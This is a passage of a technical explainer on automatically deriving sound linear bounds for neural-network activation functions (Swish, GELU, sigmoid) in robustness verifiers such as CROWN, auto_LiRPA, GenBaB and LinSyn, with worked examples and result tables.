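# Automated synthesis of sound linear bounds for arbitrary activation functions

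## Why verifiers need a linear bound for every activation function

A neural network verifier is a program that proves statements about a network's behaviour on every input in a region, whereas a test checks only the inputs someone chose. Researchers most often study robustness, the property that a small change to the input should not change the answer. For example, *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) describes a photograph whose label should not change from "person" to "cupboard" when a few pixels are altered.

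A classifier computes a score for each class and chooses the class with the highest score. It is robust around an input if the right class keeps the highest score throughout the box of inputs whose every coordinate lies within ε of the original. If the verifier proves this, the original is a certified input. Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, let each pixel of a 28-by-28 image of a handwritten digit change by up to 8/255. That box has 784 dimensions, so checking a sample of its inputs cannot prove robustness.

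Exact methods scale badly. Finding the smallest harmful perturbation is NP-complete even for networks with the simplest activation functions, so nobody knows a fast algorithm for the general case. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) notes that the exact solver Reluplex could need several hours for a network with 5 inputs, 5 outputs and 300 neurons. The paper's own approximate method, CROWN, handled more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. CROWN and its descendant α,β-CROWN both work by bound propagation. α,β-CROWN took first place in the field's annual competition in 2026, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). Bound propagation is faster than exact methods, but it sometimes fails to prove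 a true statement.

### Bound propagation on a small network

A network alternates between affine steps, which multiply numbers by weights and add constants, and activation functions, which apply a fixed curve to each resulting number separately. Affine steps pose no difficulty because combining linear expressions linearly gives another linear expression, but applying a curve breaks this linearity. Bound propagation therefore replaces each curve with two straight lines, one above it and one below.

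Take a network with inputs x₁ and x₂, each anywhere in [−1, 1], and one hidden layer of two neurons with the activation function Swish, swish(x) = x / (1 + e^(−x)):

z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂

h₁ = swish(z₁) and h₂ = swish(z₂)

y₁ = h₁ + 2 and y₂ = h₂

The verifier must prove that the first class has the higher score everywhere in the box, which means that y₁ − y₂ = h₁ − h₂ + 2 stays above zero.

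Both z₁ and z₂ range over [−2, 2]. On that interval Swish bends upward throughout, so the chord between its end points lies above it and every tangent lies below it. The chord and the tangent at zero give

0.5z ≤ swish(z) ≤ 0.5z + 0.762 for every z in [−2, 2],

where 0.762 is 0.7616 rounded up, to keep the line above the curve. Now substitute. The difference y₁ − y₂ contains h₁ with a plus sign, so a lower bound on the difference needs the lower line for h₁. It contains h₂ with a minus sign, so there the upper line goes in:

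y₁ − y₂ ≥ 0.5z₁ − (0.5z₂ + 0.762) + 2 = 0.5(x₁ + x₂) − 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 1.238 = x₂ + 1.238.

The smallest value of x₂ + 1.238 on the box is 0.238. That is positive, and the claim is proved.

Constant ranges would have failed here. Each hidden value lies between −0.279 and 1.762, so the ranges only guarantee y₁ − y₂ ≥ −0.279 − 1.762 + 2 = −0.041. The lines do better because they express both neurons in terms of the same inputs, so x₁ cancels. The substitution also has to start from the difference of the scores. Bounding the two scores separately with the same lines gives y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 1.762, which doesn't establish which score is larger.

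The activation function enters the calculation only through its two lines, so replacing Swish with ReLU, max(0, x), changes no other step. On [−2, 2] the lower line can still be 0.5z, and the upper line becomes 0.5z + 1. The final bound drops to exactly 0, which is tight because the two scores tie at x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1.

In a deeper network the verifier repeats the substitution layer by layer until only inputs remain. Before it can choose the lines for a hidden neuron, it needs an interval for that neuron, which it gets by running the same procedure on the earlier layers. According to Kern and colleagues, the running time therefore grows with the square of the number of layers. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) presents auto_LiRPA, a library that automates the substitution for networks of any structure but still needs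 a pair of lines for each elementary nonlinear operation.

### Sound and tight

The task that remains is easy to write down. Given a function f and an interval [l, u], return four numbers a, b, c and d such that

a·x + b ≤ f(x) ≤ c·x + d for every x in [l, u].

For a function of several inputs, the interval becomes a box, each line becomes a plane with one coefficient per input, and the inequality must hold at every point of the box. *LinSyn* (Paulsen and Wang, 2022) needs this version for LSTM networks, which process text and other sequences, because they multiply one activation by another, as in sigmoid(x)·tanh(y).

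A pair of lines is sound if the inequality holds for every real x in the interval. If the lines are unsound, a verifier can report a proof of a false claim, even for a single neuron. Let y = swish(x) + 0.275 on [−2, 2], and let the claim be y > 0. The claim is false because Swish falls to −0.2785 near x = −1.28, which makes y slightly negative. Suppose someone evaluates Swish only at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, finds that the lowest value is −0.2689, and uses the horizontal line at −0.27 as the lower bound. Substituting that bound gives y ≥ 0.005, so the verifier reports that the claim is proved.

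A loose bound can leave a true property unproved. If the constant is changed to 0.3, the claim becomes true with about 0.02 to spare. A lower line at −0.5 is sound but gives only y ≥ −0.2, so the verifier cannot prove the claim.

These errors are not equally serious. The competition's rules, as described by Ladner and colleagues, award 10 points for a correct answer and none for "unknown", and deduct 150 for an incorrect one, so one false proof cancels fifteen correct results. Outside a competition, the penalty should probably be even larger, because someone may rely on the proof to deploy a system.

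Sound bounds vary in tightness, which is usually measured by the area between the line and the function, or the volume when there are several inputs. Biktairov and Deshmukh (2023) point out in *SOL* that the area under a straight line equals the width of the interval times the line's height at the midpoint. The tightest upper line is therefore the sound one that is lowest at the midpoint, and the tightest lower line is the sound one that is highest there.

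Area is only a proxy, and the two Swish examples above show that it can mislead. On [−2, 2], the line 0.5x beats the horizontal line at −0.279 by area because it is higher at the midpoint (0 versus −0.279). It is also the better choice in the two-input network, where using the horizontal line as the lower bound for h₁ makes the final result fall back to −0.041, and the proof fails. But for the single neuron with constant 0.3, the horizontal line proves the claim, while 0.5x gives only y ≥ −0.7. The best line therefore depends on the rest of the network. An ideal measure would have to involve every neuron, which Paulsen and Wang consider impractical to compute, so most methods use area. Others, such as α-CROWN, start from a reasonable line and then adjust its slope to improve the bound on the final output.

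### Why hand derivation falls behind

The derivation for ReLU is short. If the interval lies on one side of zero, the function is a straight line there. If the interval contains zero, the chord is the upper bound, and any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 is a lower bound.

Sigmoid, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), and tanh already take more work. Both curves bend upward to the left of zero and downward to the right, so Zhang and colleagues choose the upper line by where the interval lies. If the interval is to the right of zero, a tangent at any of its points lies above the curve. If it is to the left, the upper line is the chord joining the curve's endpoints on the interval. If the interval contains zero, the upper line starts at the curve's left endpoint and is tangent to the curve at some point t ≥ 0, which the verifier has to find by solving an equation. If t falls beyond the interval's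 right end, the verifier uses the chord instead. The lower line needs its own set of cases.

Newer networks use other curves:

| Function | Formula | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| GELU | x·Φ(x), with Φ(x) = ½(1 + erf(x/√2)) | dips to about −0.17 near x = −0.75, then rises |
| Swish | x / (1 + e^(−x)) | dips to about −0.28 near x = −1.28, then rises |
| Mish | x·tanh(ln(1 + e^x)) | dips to about −0.31 near x = −1.19, then rises |
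| Log Log | 1 − e^(−e^x) | climbs from 0 to 1, and passes 0.63 at x = 0 |

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. GELU appears in the language models GPT and BERT, and variants of Swish appear in LLaMA. Papers don't all use the same formula for GELU. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) defines it with erf, as in the table, while Paulsen and Wang use a close approximation, 0.5x(1 + tanh(√(2/π)(x + 0.044715x³))). The two curves differ slightly, so a proof for one does not automatically cover the other.

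Swish, GELU and Mish don't fit the sigmoid's cases. Swish is concave below about −2.4, convex from there to 2.4, and concave again above that. GELU follows the same pattern, with the changes at ±√2. With three regions instead of two, the ends of an interval can fall in six combinations instead of three, and each needs a line and a proof. Swish and GELU satisfy f(x) = x + f(−x), which lets an expert carry bounds from one interval over to its mirror image, but Mish has no such symmetry. Log Log is easier because it has only one inflection point, at zero, so the sigmoid's construction carries over, though someone still has to notice that and prove it.

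Experts derive these bounds, and the work is slow. Paulsen and Wang observe that bounds for a single new function or layer type have merited their own papers, and that a later paper nearly tripled precision just by tightening the existing sigmoid and tanh bounds. An expert's bound can therefore be sound but stay loose for years. Kern and colleagues counted 1,340 lines of code for the relaxations in α-CROWN and 154 in their own more automatic method, covering only the activation functions that both support.

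Popular functions do eventually gain support. In 2023 Biktairov and Deshmukh called networks with GELU or Swish "effectively uncertifiable", and by 2026 α-CROWN had a hand-derived bound for GELU. But *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) lists the main bound-propagation tools, from DeepPoly to β-CROWN, and finds that none of them supports PReLU natively. PReLU is ReLU with a trainable slope for negative inputs. It has two straight pieces and is simpler than any function in the table, so mathematical difficulty cannot be the whole explanation, and some functions lack support because nobody has added it yet.

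### One interval at a time, or all of them in advance

There are two ways to automate the derivation. The first, which LinSyn uses, is to wait until the verifier reaches a neuron, when l and u are known numbers, and then find two lines and prove that they bound the function on that interval. Each proof is comparatively small because x is the only unknown for an ordinary activation function, but LinSyn must repeat the work for every neuron and every image. Paulsen and Wang report that a pair of bounds typically takes under a hundredth of a second. The digit-recognition networks that Kern and colleagues tested have 2,608 hidden neurons, so processing the neurons one at a time could take up to about 26 seconds for one pass over one image.

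The alternative is to find a generator function before any verification starts: a rule that takes l and u and returns a, b, c and d. At run time the verifier only evaluates the rule. Hand-derived bounds are generator functions too, written by people. The difficulty moves into the proof, which now has to cover every interval at once:

for all l ≤ u in the permitted range, and all x in [l, u]: a(l, u)·x + b(l, u) ≤ f(x) ≤ c(l, u)·x + d(l, u).

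Here l, u and x are all unknowns, and the coefficients are usually complicated functions of l and u. The permitted range is finite in practice, so the verifier needs a fallback for any neuron whose interval falls outside it.

### Four standard tools

Interval arithmetic evaluates a formula on whole intervals. The sum of [p, q] and [r, s] is [p + r, q + s], and their product runs from the smallest to the largest of the four products of endpoints. The result always contains every possible value, so it is safe to use in proofs. But it is often too wide, because the rules treat each occurrence of a repeated variable as independent. For Swish, x·sigmoid(x), on [−2, 2], interval arithmetic multiplies [−2, 2] by [0.119, 0.881] and returns about [−1.762, 1.762], although Swish never goes below −0.279.

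Linear programming finds the best value of a linear expression subject to linear inequalities, and solvers do it very fast. It can be used to search for a bounding line even though f is curved, because the value f(xᵢ) at a sample point xᵢ is a number, which makes the condition c·xᵢ + d ≥ f(xᵢ) linear in the unknowns c and d. Minimising the line's height at the midpoint subject to a few dozen such conditions gives the tightest line over the samples, but the line is not guaranteed to stay above f between them.

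An SMT solver decides whether a logical formula over numbers has a solution. To check the bound swish(x) ≥ −0.27 for −2 ≤ x ≤ 2, the solver looks for a counterexample, an x in that range with swish(x) < −0.27. One exists near −1.28, so the false proof above fails. No x in the range gives swish(x) < −0.28, and a solver that establishes this has proved the bound swish(x) ≥ −0.28. Formulas with exponentials are much harder to decide than purely linear ones, and only some solvers accept them.

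A Lipschitz constant for f is a number L such that |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L·|x − y| for all x and y in the interval, so it limits how much f can change between samples. For Swish, L = 1.1 works. Every point of [−2, 2] is within 0.5 of one of the five integers tried earlier, so Swish can fall at most 0.55 below the lowest sampled value. This gives a sound lower bound of −0.82, which is too low to prove the claim about the single neuron with constant 0.3. Sampling every 0.01 reduces the possible drop to 0.0055 and raises the bound to about −0.284, which is enough to prove the claim.

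## Bounding a function through the operations in its formula

The formula for Swish, x·sigmoid(x), contains two nonlinear operations: a sigmoid and a multiplication. Experts derived linear bounds for both operations years ago, so a program can bound Swish without anyone studying Swish itself. It bounds the sigmoid, bounds the product, and substitutes one result into the other. This method, called decomposition, works for every function built from supported operations and needs no samples, solver or new proof, but the resulting bounds can be much looser than necessary.

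### From a program to a graph

auto_LiRPA, the library that Xu and colleagues introduced, applies decomposition to whole networks. The user writes the network as an ordinary program in PyTorch, a widely used framework for neural networks. As auto_LiRPA's *Quick Start* shows, the rest takes a few lines of code: wrap the program in a class named BoundedModule, attach a permitted perturbation to the input, and call compute_bounds. The library turns the program into a graph in which each node is one operation and each edge carries a result to the operation that uses it. A program that computes Swish as x·sigmoid(x) gives three nodes: the input x, the sigmoid z = sigmoid(x), and the product x·z. The input feeds both of the others.

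Each type of operation has its own Python class, which contains the hand-derived linear bounds for that operation. auto_LiRPA's *API Usage* lists the class's main functions. One computes the operation's ordinary value, and another computes its range by interval arithmetic. For linear bounds, bound_forward works from the input to the output, and bound_backward works from the output back to the input. bound_backward performs the substitution from the two-neuron example. It takes the coefficients on the node's output and returns coefficients on the node's inputs, plus a constant.

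Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, write the rule out. Suppose the bound so far is h ≥ A·z + k, and the lines for z are

a·x + b ≤ z ≤ c·x + d.

Let A₊ be A if A is positive and zero otherwise, and let A₋ be A if A is negative and zero otherwise. Then

h ≥ (A₊·a + A₋·c)·x + A₊·b + A₋·d + k.

Once the expression A·x + k contains only the network's inputs x, each within ε of its original value in x₀, the smallest value of the expression is A·x₀ − ε‖A‖₁ + k, where ‖A‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients in A.

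The user chooses how the library computes the input interval of each nonlinear node. Interval arithmetic is faster, but running a separate backward pass for every hidden node usually gives narrower intervals.

### Swish on [−1.5, 5.5]

Paulsen and Wang use this interval to illustrate decomposition in auto_LiRPA, and they give the lower bound as −0.15x − 0.495 and the upper bound as 0.825x + 0.96. As printed, both bounds are unsound. At x = −1.5, Swish equals −0.2736, but the lower bound is −0.27 and the upper bound is −0.2775, so each is on the wrong side of Swish by about 0.004. The errors come from rounding intermediate values to two digits. The calculation below repeats the steps with four digits and rounds every number in the safe direction.

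On this interval the sigmoid rises from 0.1824 to 0.9960. Its upper line starts at the left end of the curve and touches it again near x = 0.71. The matching construction for the lower line would touch the curve near −1.86, which is outside the interval, so the chord takes its place:

0.1162x + 0.3567 ≤ z ≤ 0.2208x + 0.5137.

Next comes the product. Since x is at least −1.5 and z is at least 0.1824, neither x + 1.5 nor z − 0.1824 can be negative, and so their product can't be negative either. Multiplying out (x + 1.5)(z − 0.1824) ≥ 0 gives

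x·z ≥ 0.1824x − 1.5z + 0.2736.

In the same way, (x + 1.5)(0.996 − z) ≥ 0 gives

x·z ≤ 0.996x − 1.5z + 1.494.

Both right-hand sides are planes over x and z. The last step removes z. Its coefficient is −1.5, which is negative, so the lower bound takes the sigmoid's upper line and the upper bound takes its lower line:

swish(x) ≥ 0.1824x − 1.5(0.2208x + 0.5137) + 0.2736 = −0.1488x − 0.49695

swish(x) ≤ 0.996x − 1.5(0.1162x + 0.3567) + 1.494 = 0.8217x + 0.95895

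In the graph, x has a coefficient from each of two paths. For the lower bound, the library adds 0.1824, which comes directly from the product, and −0.3312, which comes through the sigmoid.

The upper line is as good as possible, apart from rounding. It is the chord of Swish, about 0.8216x + 0.9589, and no sound upper line can pass below this chord because it meets the curve at both ends. Paulsen and Wang describe LinSyn's upper line as slightly better than the composed one, but the composed line could not be improved if it were computed with enough digits.

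The composed lower line is much looser than the best possible one, which is about 1.063x − 0.370. The best line touches Swish near x = 1.66 and meets it again at x = 5.5. These points lie on either side of the midpoint, x = 2, so no sound lower line can be higher at the midpoint. There, the upper line is at 2.602, the composed lower line at −0.795 and the best lower line at 1.756. The area between the upper and lower lines is their gap at the midpoint times the interval's width of 7, which gives 23.8 for the composed pair and 5.9 for the best pair. Decomposition therefore leaves about four times the necessary area, with all the excess below the curve.

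### Where the looseness comes from

At x = 2 Swish is 1.762, so the composed lower line is 2.56 too low. This gap comes from replacing the sigmoid with a straight line and the product with a plane. Even with the exact value sigmoid(2) = 0.8808, the plane gives only −0.683, so the sigmoid's line accounts for about 0.11 of the gap and the product's plane for about 2.44.

The plane is so low because it has to lie below x·z on an entire rectangle, with x from −1.5 to 5.5 and z from 0.1824 to 0.996. At the corner where x = −1.5 and z = 0.996, the product is −1.494, and the lower plane passes exactly through that point. Swish never gets near this corner, because z is 0.1824 when x = −1.5, but the product rule includes it because it treats x and z as independent.

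Paulsen and Wang explain the looseness in a slightly different order. They say that approximating the sigmoid loses some information about x, and that the multiplication then loses part of the relationship between its two factors. On this interval, though, even an exact treatment of the sigmoid would barely reduce the looseness.

The upper plane avoids this looseness only because it happens to touch x·z at the corners x = −1.5, z = 0.1824 and x = 5.5, z = 0.996, which are the two ends of the actual curve. For x·sigmoid(−x), which equals x − swish(x), the upper line would be the loose one instead.

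Researchers in global optimisation, who search for the provably best value of a formula, call this defect the dependency problem. Wilhelm, Wang and Stuber (2022), in *Convex and Concave Envelopes of Artificial Neural Network Activation Functions*, report that it often makes composed bounds weak for activation functions. They addressed it with further hand derivation, working out envelopes for a library of activations that includes Swish and GELU. A function's envelopes are the tightest convex function below it and the tightest concave function above it.

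The number of times x appears in the formula partly indicates how bad the problem will be. Log Log, 1 − e^(−e^x), contains x only once, so there is no connection between occurrences to lose, although each exponential still adds an approximation error. The tanh version of GELU contains x three times, so the connections between those occurrences can be lost.

### Which functions have lines of their own

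A function no longer has to be decomposed once someone adds a class for it, and more functions now have one. In 2022 Paulsen and Wang described GELU as a function that auto_LiRPA had to break into parts. The project's release notes, copied through December 2025 on Ecosyste.ms' *auto_LiRPA* page, list adjustable bounds for ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and max-pooling in 2021 and for sine, cosine and GELU in 2023. Shi and colleagues also verified networks containing multiplication, division, squares, square roots and exponentials.

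The notes do not name Swish, Mish or Log Log, though an entry from September 2022 mentions "more activation functions" without listing them. The definite answer for a particular version is in the code, where the file bound_op_map.py maps each operator's name to the class that bounds it. A function without an entry there must be decomposed into operators that have one, or given a new class.

How a program implements a function also matters. If it uses GELU's tanh formula, the graph contains a tanh, a cube and some products instead of a single GELU node.

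### Adding an operator by hand

A user who isn't satisfied with the composed lines can give Swish a class of its own. auto_LiRPA's *Custom Operators* sets out the procedure, which looks like this for Swish:

1. Write a subclass of PyTorch's autograd.Function that computes x·sigmoid(x). Give it a symbolic method, so that the export to ONNX, a standard format for network graphs, produces one node with a name such as MySwish.
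2. Write a PyTorch module that calls this function through .apply(), and use it in the network.
3. Write a subclass of Bound, say BoundMySwish, which contains the bounds.
4. Pass the dictionary {"MySwish": BoundMySwish} to BoundedModule as its custom_ops argument.

The third step contains all the mathematics. The function for interval arithmetic has a default version that works only for monotonic operations. Swish falls until about −1.28 and then rises, so the user's code must return −0.2785 as the lower end whenever the interval contains that minimum. The backward function is harder to write because it needs two sound lines for every interval that can arise, including all six combinations of convex and concave regions.

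The user must derive those lines and prove that they are sound. None of the documented steps checks the result. If the class returns a line that crosses the curve, the library will substitute it like any other, and the verifier can then report a false proof. The difficulty doesn't arise in the documentation's example, an operator named PlusConstant, because adding a constant is already linear.

Paulsen and Wang built LinSyn to fill this gap. It is a bounding module for auto_LiRPA that automatically generates linear bounds and proves them sound.

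### Bounds with an adjustable slope

Shi and colleagues improved results in a different way with GenBaB, a method published at the TACAS conference in 2025 and included in α,β-CROWN. It adds hand-derived bounds with adjustable slopes for several operations and splits difficult intervals into pieces.

The adjustable bound for multiplication starts from the fact that two different planes lie below x·z and leave the same volume over the rectangle. One is the plane in the Swish calculation. The other comes from the opposite ends of the two ranges: (5.5 − x)(0.996 − z) ≥ 0 gives x·z ≥ 0.996x + 5.5z − 5.478. Any weighted average of two sound lower bounds is also a sound lower bound, so the verifier can use

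α·(one plane) + (1 − α)·(the other), with α anywhere from 0 to 1,

and search for the α that improves the network's final output. The upper bound works the same way.

For Swish on [−1.5, 5.5], using only the other plane gives the lower line 1.6351x − 3.51615 and reduces the area only from 23.8 to 19.9. No other weighting reduces it further, whichever sound lines bound the sigmoid, because both planes are still bounds over the whole rectangle.

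Shi and colleagues treat GELU as one function, which allows more freedom in choosing its bounds. When the interval contains zero, the upper line is the chord. The lower line can be any tangent whose point of contact lies between two limits. The tangent at one limit passes through the left end of the curve, and the tangent at the other passes through the right end. The verifier finds both limits by binary search.

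The same construction would suit Swish on [−1.5, 5.5], where any tangent that touches the curve between −1.5 and about 1.66 is a sound lower bound. The tangent at 1.66, 1.063x − 0.370, leaves the smallest area between line and curve, but it drops to −1.96 at the left end of the interval, which is worse than the composed line's lowest value of −1.32. The tangent at −1.28 is horizontal and never goes below −0.279. An adjustable bound lets the verifier choose whichever of these lines suits the rest of the network, instead of fixing one in advance.

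Sine requires more cases. If the chord lies entirely above or below the curve, the verifier uses it as the bound on that side and a tangent with an adjustable point of contact as the other bound. When the interval covers several peaks and troughs, a lower line must stay below every trough. The limits of the adjustment again come from tangents through the two ends of the curve, after the verifier has shifted each end by whole periods into a standard range. Halfway through the adjustment, the tangent is the horizontal line y = −1.

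The library first runs ordinary bound propagation, then improves the slopes by gradient steps. By default, according to auto_LiRPA's *Bound Options*, it keeps the best result found and optimises only the last layer's bounds. Neurons in one layer can share slopes, which saves memory in very large networks but loosens the bound slightly.

### Splitting the interval

Branch and bound shortens the intervals, which reduces the area that even the best-sloped straight line must leave next to a curve. If the first attempt at a proof fails, the verifier picks a neuron with interval [l, u] and a point p inside it, and treats [l, p] and [p, u] as separate problems. The original claim holds if both proofs succeed. The verifier keeps splitting any piece that still fails until every piece is proved or time runs out.

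For ReLU the only sensible p is zero, because the function is exactly linear on either side. Curved functions have no such point. Take Swish on [−1.5, 5.5] again, and split at zero. On the right-hand piece x runs from 0 to 5.5 and z from 0.5 to 0.996, so the product rule gives simply

0.5x ≤ swish(x) ≤ 0.996x.

The area between these lines is 7.5. The left-hand piece adds 0.4, for a total of 7.9, a third of the original 23.8. Other points do better still:

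| Split point | Area with composed lines | Area with the best lines for Swish as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| none | 23.8 | 5.9 |
| 0 | 7.9 | 1.2 |
| 2 (the middle) | 5.5 | 2.3 |
| the best point in each case | 4.7, at about 1.3 | 0.8, at about 0.5 |

(The composed lines follow the same recipe as before. Where the sigmoid bends only one way, they use its chord and its tangent at the midpoint.)

Splitting at the middle is reasonable for the composed lines but poor for the whole-function lines, where the best point leaves about a third of the area. The best place to split thus depends on both the function and how the verifier draws its lines. With one split, the composed lines also leave slightly less area than the best unsplit lines. But the search grows quickly with each split neuron. Splitting twenty neurons once each can produce about a million subproblems, whereas a tighter line adds no work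 to the search.

GenBaB computes its split points before verification begins. For each type of nonlinearity in a network, it goes through pairs of interval endpoints l and u between −5 and 5 in steps of 0.01, tries the possible split points p for each pair, and stores the one that minimises the total area between the lines on the two pieces. During verification it looks up the nearest stored pair. An interval such as [−1.5, 5.5] extends past the edge of the table, so the nearest entry would be the one for [−1.5, 5]. If the stored point is unusable, GenBaB tries the middle of the interval.

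A poor entry in such a table wastes time but can't make a proof unsound, because any p between l and u splits the interval into two pieces that cover it.

Operations with two inputs have four interval endpoints instead of two, so Shi and colleagues increased the step to 0.1. The resulting table still takes 800 megabytes, compared with 4 megabytes for a function of one input. Computing the points took 49 seconds for a sigmoid network, 82 for GELU and 112 for sine. It took between 12 and 13 minutes for LSTMs and for vision transformers, which are image classifiers with many multiplications and divisions. The computation happens only once per network, so the time matters little over many images.

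When one value feeds several nonlinear operations, GenBaB adds up their areas and picks one splitting point for all of them. For example, splitting x in a decomposed Swish narrows the inputs of both the sigmoid and the product.

### Choosing the neuron

A network can have thousands of neurons, and most splits achieve little. Testing every candidate split would require a complete bound computation for each, so verifiers use a quick estimate instead. Shi and colleagues call their estimate Bound Propagation with Shortcuts (BBPS).

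The estimate reuses work from the first attempt at the proof. While computing the interval of a hidden neuron v, the verifier found linear bounds on v in terms of the network's inputs, and GenBaB saves them. Splitting v changes only the lines of the operations that v feeds directly. GenBaB recomputes those lines for each piece, which gives a new coefficient A on v and a new constant k in the output bound h ≥ A·v + k. It then substitutes the saved bounds for v to get a bound in terms of the inputs, without going through the layers in between. The resulting number estimates how good the output bound would be after the split.

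BaBSR, an older heuristic for ReLU networks, stops one node before the split neuron and discards the remaining coefficients. This saves some computation, but those coefficients describe how the neuron depends on the input, and Shi and colleagues found that the cruder estimate is often too imprecise for curved functions.

### How much splitting helps

The main experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Shi and colleagues trained their own networks to resist small perturbations, and let each pixel change by up to 1/255. For each network, they removed the images that plain CROWN could already certify and those for which an attack found a counterexample, then kept the first 100 of the rest. The verifier had 300 seconds per image on one graphics card. The table shows how many of the 100 images the verifier certified, where "4×100" means four layers of 100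 neurons.

| Network | No splitting | Split in the middle, BaBSR-style choice of neuron | Split in the middle, BBPS | BBPS and split-point table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid 4×100 | 28 | 34 | 57 | 58 |
| Tanh 4×100 | 25 | 34 | 48 | 49 |
| Sine 4×100 | 4 | 9 | 56 | 60 |
| Sine 4×500 | 4 | 7 | 21 | 22 |
| GELU 4×100 | 44 | 64 | 74 | 82 |
| GELU 4×500 | 27 | 39 | 36 | 39 |

Because of the filtering, these are success rates on hard images and don't measure the share of all images that a verifier could certify. The comparison between columns is still fair. Most of the gain on sigmoid, tanh and sine comes from choosing the right neuron, and the split-point table adds at most four images there. The table adds eight on the smaller GELU network. On the larger GELU network, BBPS did slightly worse than the older heuristic, and the table only made up the difference.

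Larger perturbations reduce the benefit for some functions. With pixel changes of up to 8/255 on 4×100 networks, splitting raised the count from 2 to 22 for sine but only from 34 to 35 for GELU.

Splitting also helps little when the first bounds are very loose. Shi and colleagues tested eight older sigmoid and tanh networks for handwritten digits on the first 100 test images. On six of the networks, GenBaB certified more images than the same verifier without splitting. On the other two it certified no more, although a third of the images remained undecided. Shi and colleagues suspect that these networks, which had no robust training, start with intervals too wide for splitting to help. The comparison also raised doubts about the soundness of another verifier. Its published result for one network was 96 certified images out of 100, but an attack found counterexamples for 8 of the 100. If both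 counts refer to the same images, at least four of those proofs are false.

The most impressive results are on four vision transformers, where splitting raised the number of certified images from 1, 3, 11 and 7 to 49, 72, 65 and 56. These networks also contain ReLU neurons, and when Shi and colleagues split only those, the verifier certified 47, 70, 63 and 55 images. Nearly all of the improvement therefore comes from ReLU splits, which verifiers could do before GenBaB. Splitting the curved operations as well adds one or two images per network.

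Results were similar on a problem from electricity supply. A network outputs how much each power plant should generate, and the verifier has to prove that this plan satisfies physical constraints, which involve sines, squares and products. An attack found a counterexample in one of the 23 cases. GenBaB proved the other 22, compared with 16 without splitting. Splitting only the ReLU neurons proved 18 with the heuristic that α,β-CROWN normally uses for ReLU, and 21 with BBPS.

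## Fitting a candidate line to sampled points

LinSyn, which Paulsen and Wang presented at the TACAS conference in 2022, avoids the looseness of decomposition by bounding the whole function at once. It evaluates the function at a few sample points and fits a line to the values. This line is only a candidate bound because it may cross the function between samples, so LinSyn then shifts it and uses a solver to prove that the shifted line is sound. The fitting step only requires evaluating the function. An optimiser could search for the best sound line in a single step, but Paulsen and Wang found this very slow.

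The idea comes from *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019), which aimed to prove that a classifier keeps its answer when someone rotates, moves or scales an image by any amount within a range. Each pixel of a rotated image is a complicated function of the angle, because rotation involves sines and cosines and then blends neighbouring pixels. Bounding these operations one by one lost too much precision. For movements of up to a quarter of a pixel, the verifier certified only 14% of the images this way, compared with 90% using lines fitted to samples of the whole function.

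### The linear program

Suppose the upper line is c·x + d and the samples are s₁, …, sₙ. LinSyn spaces the samples evenly over [l, u] and solves this linear program:

minimise ∫ (c·x + d) dx from l to u, subject to c·sᵢ + d ≥ f(sᵢ) for every sample sᵢ.

The integral equals c·(u² − l²)/2 + d·(u − l), which is linear in c and d, and the constraints are also linear. For the lower line, the program maximises this integral, with the inequalities reversed.

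Paulsen and Wang illustrate the program with the sigmoid on [−1, 3.5], sampled at −1, 0.25, 1.5 and 2.75. The quantity to minimise is 5.625c + 4.5d, and the constraints are

−c + d ≥ 0.2689

0.25c + d ≥ 0.5622

1.5c + d ≥ 0.8176

2.75c + d ≥ 0.9399

The solution is about 0.2043x + 0.5111. This line passes through the samples at 0.25 and 1.5 and lies above the other two.

The paper gives the first coefficient as 6.625 instead of 5.625, and it gives a different solution, 0.104x + 0.649. That line violates the third and fourth constraints. At x = 1.5 its height is 0.805, but the third constraint requires at least 0.8176. The wrong coefficient can't have caused the wrong solution, because the program has the same solution with either coefficient.

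### Why only the centre matters

Dividing 5.625c + 4.5d by 4.5 gives 1.25c + d, which is the line's height at x = 1.25, the centre of the interval. This is the midpoint rule from SOL, which Biktairov and Deshmukh presented at NeurIPS 2023. To prove it for any function f, let g be a sound upper line and let x_c = (l + u)/2. The area between g and f is

∫ (g − f) dx = ∫ g dx − ∫ f dx = (u − l)·g(x_c) − ∫ f dx.

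Soundness means that g − f is never negative, so the integral equals the area between the line and f. The last step holds because a line's average height over an interval is its height at the midpoint. The width u − l and the integral of f don't depend on the choice of line, so minimising the area is the same as minimising g(x_c).

In a footnote to the LinSyn paper, Paulsen and Wang report that they also tried minimising the volume between the line and the function instead of the volume under the line. The results were almost identical because, for sound lines, the two quantities differ only by a constant. They can differ slightly more if a candidate line crosses the function.

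The upper concave hull of f, the smallest concave function that is nowhere below f, determines how low a sound upper line can be at x_c. Its graph is shaped like a string pulled tight over the graph of f. Biktairov and Deshmukh prove that a sound upper line g has the least possible area exactly when g(x_c) equals the hull's height at x_c.

The hull is the smallest concave function above f. A straight line is concave, so any line above f is also above the hull or touching it, and no sound line can be lower than the hull at x_c. At each point inside the interval, a concave function has a line that touches it there and never goes below it. This line is the tangent where the function is smooth, and at a corner there are several such lines. A line that touches the hull at x_c in this way never goes below f, so it is sound. The hull's height at x_c is therefore the minimum, and a sound line is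 optimal when it reaches that height.

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) takes the opposite approach and defines the hull's height at each point as the lowest height that sound lines can approach there. The theorem follows immediately from this definition.

For an interval that contains zero, ReLU's lower hull is ReLU itself, so the best lower line must touch ReLU at the interval's centre. The only line that does so without rising above ReLU is y = x when the centre is positive and y = 0 when it is negative. This matches the rule that experts had already found by hand. When the centre is zero, every line through the origin with a slope from 0 to 1 leaves the same area between itself and ReLU, so the best line is not always unique.

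### Functions that need no samples

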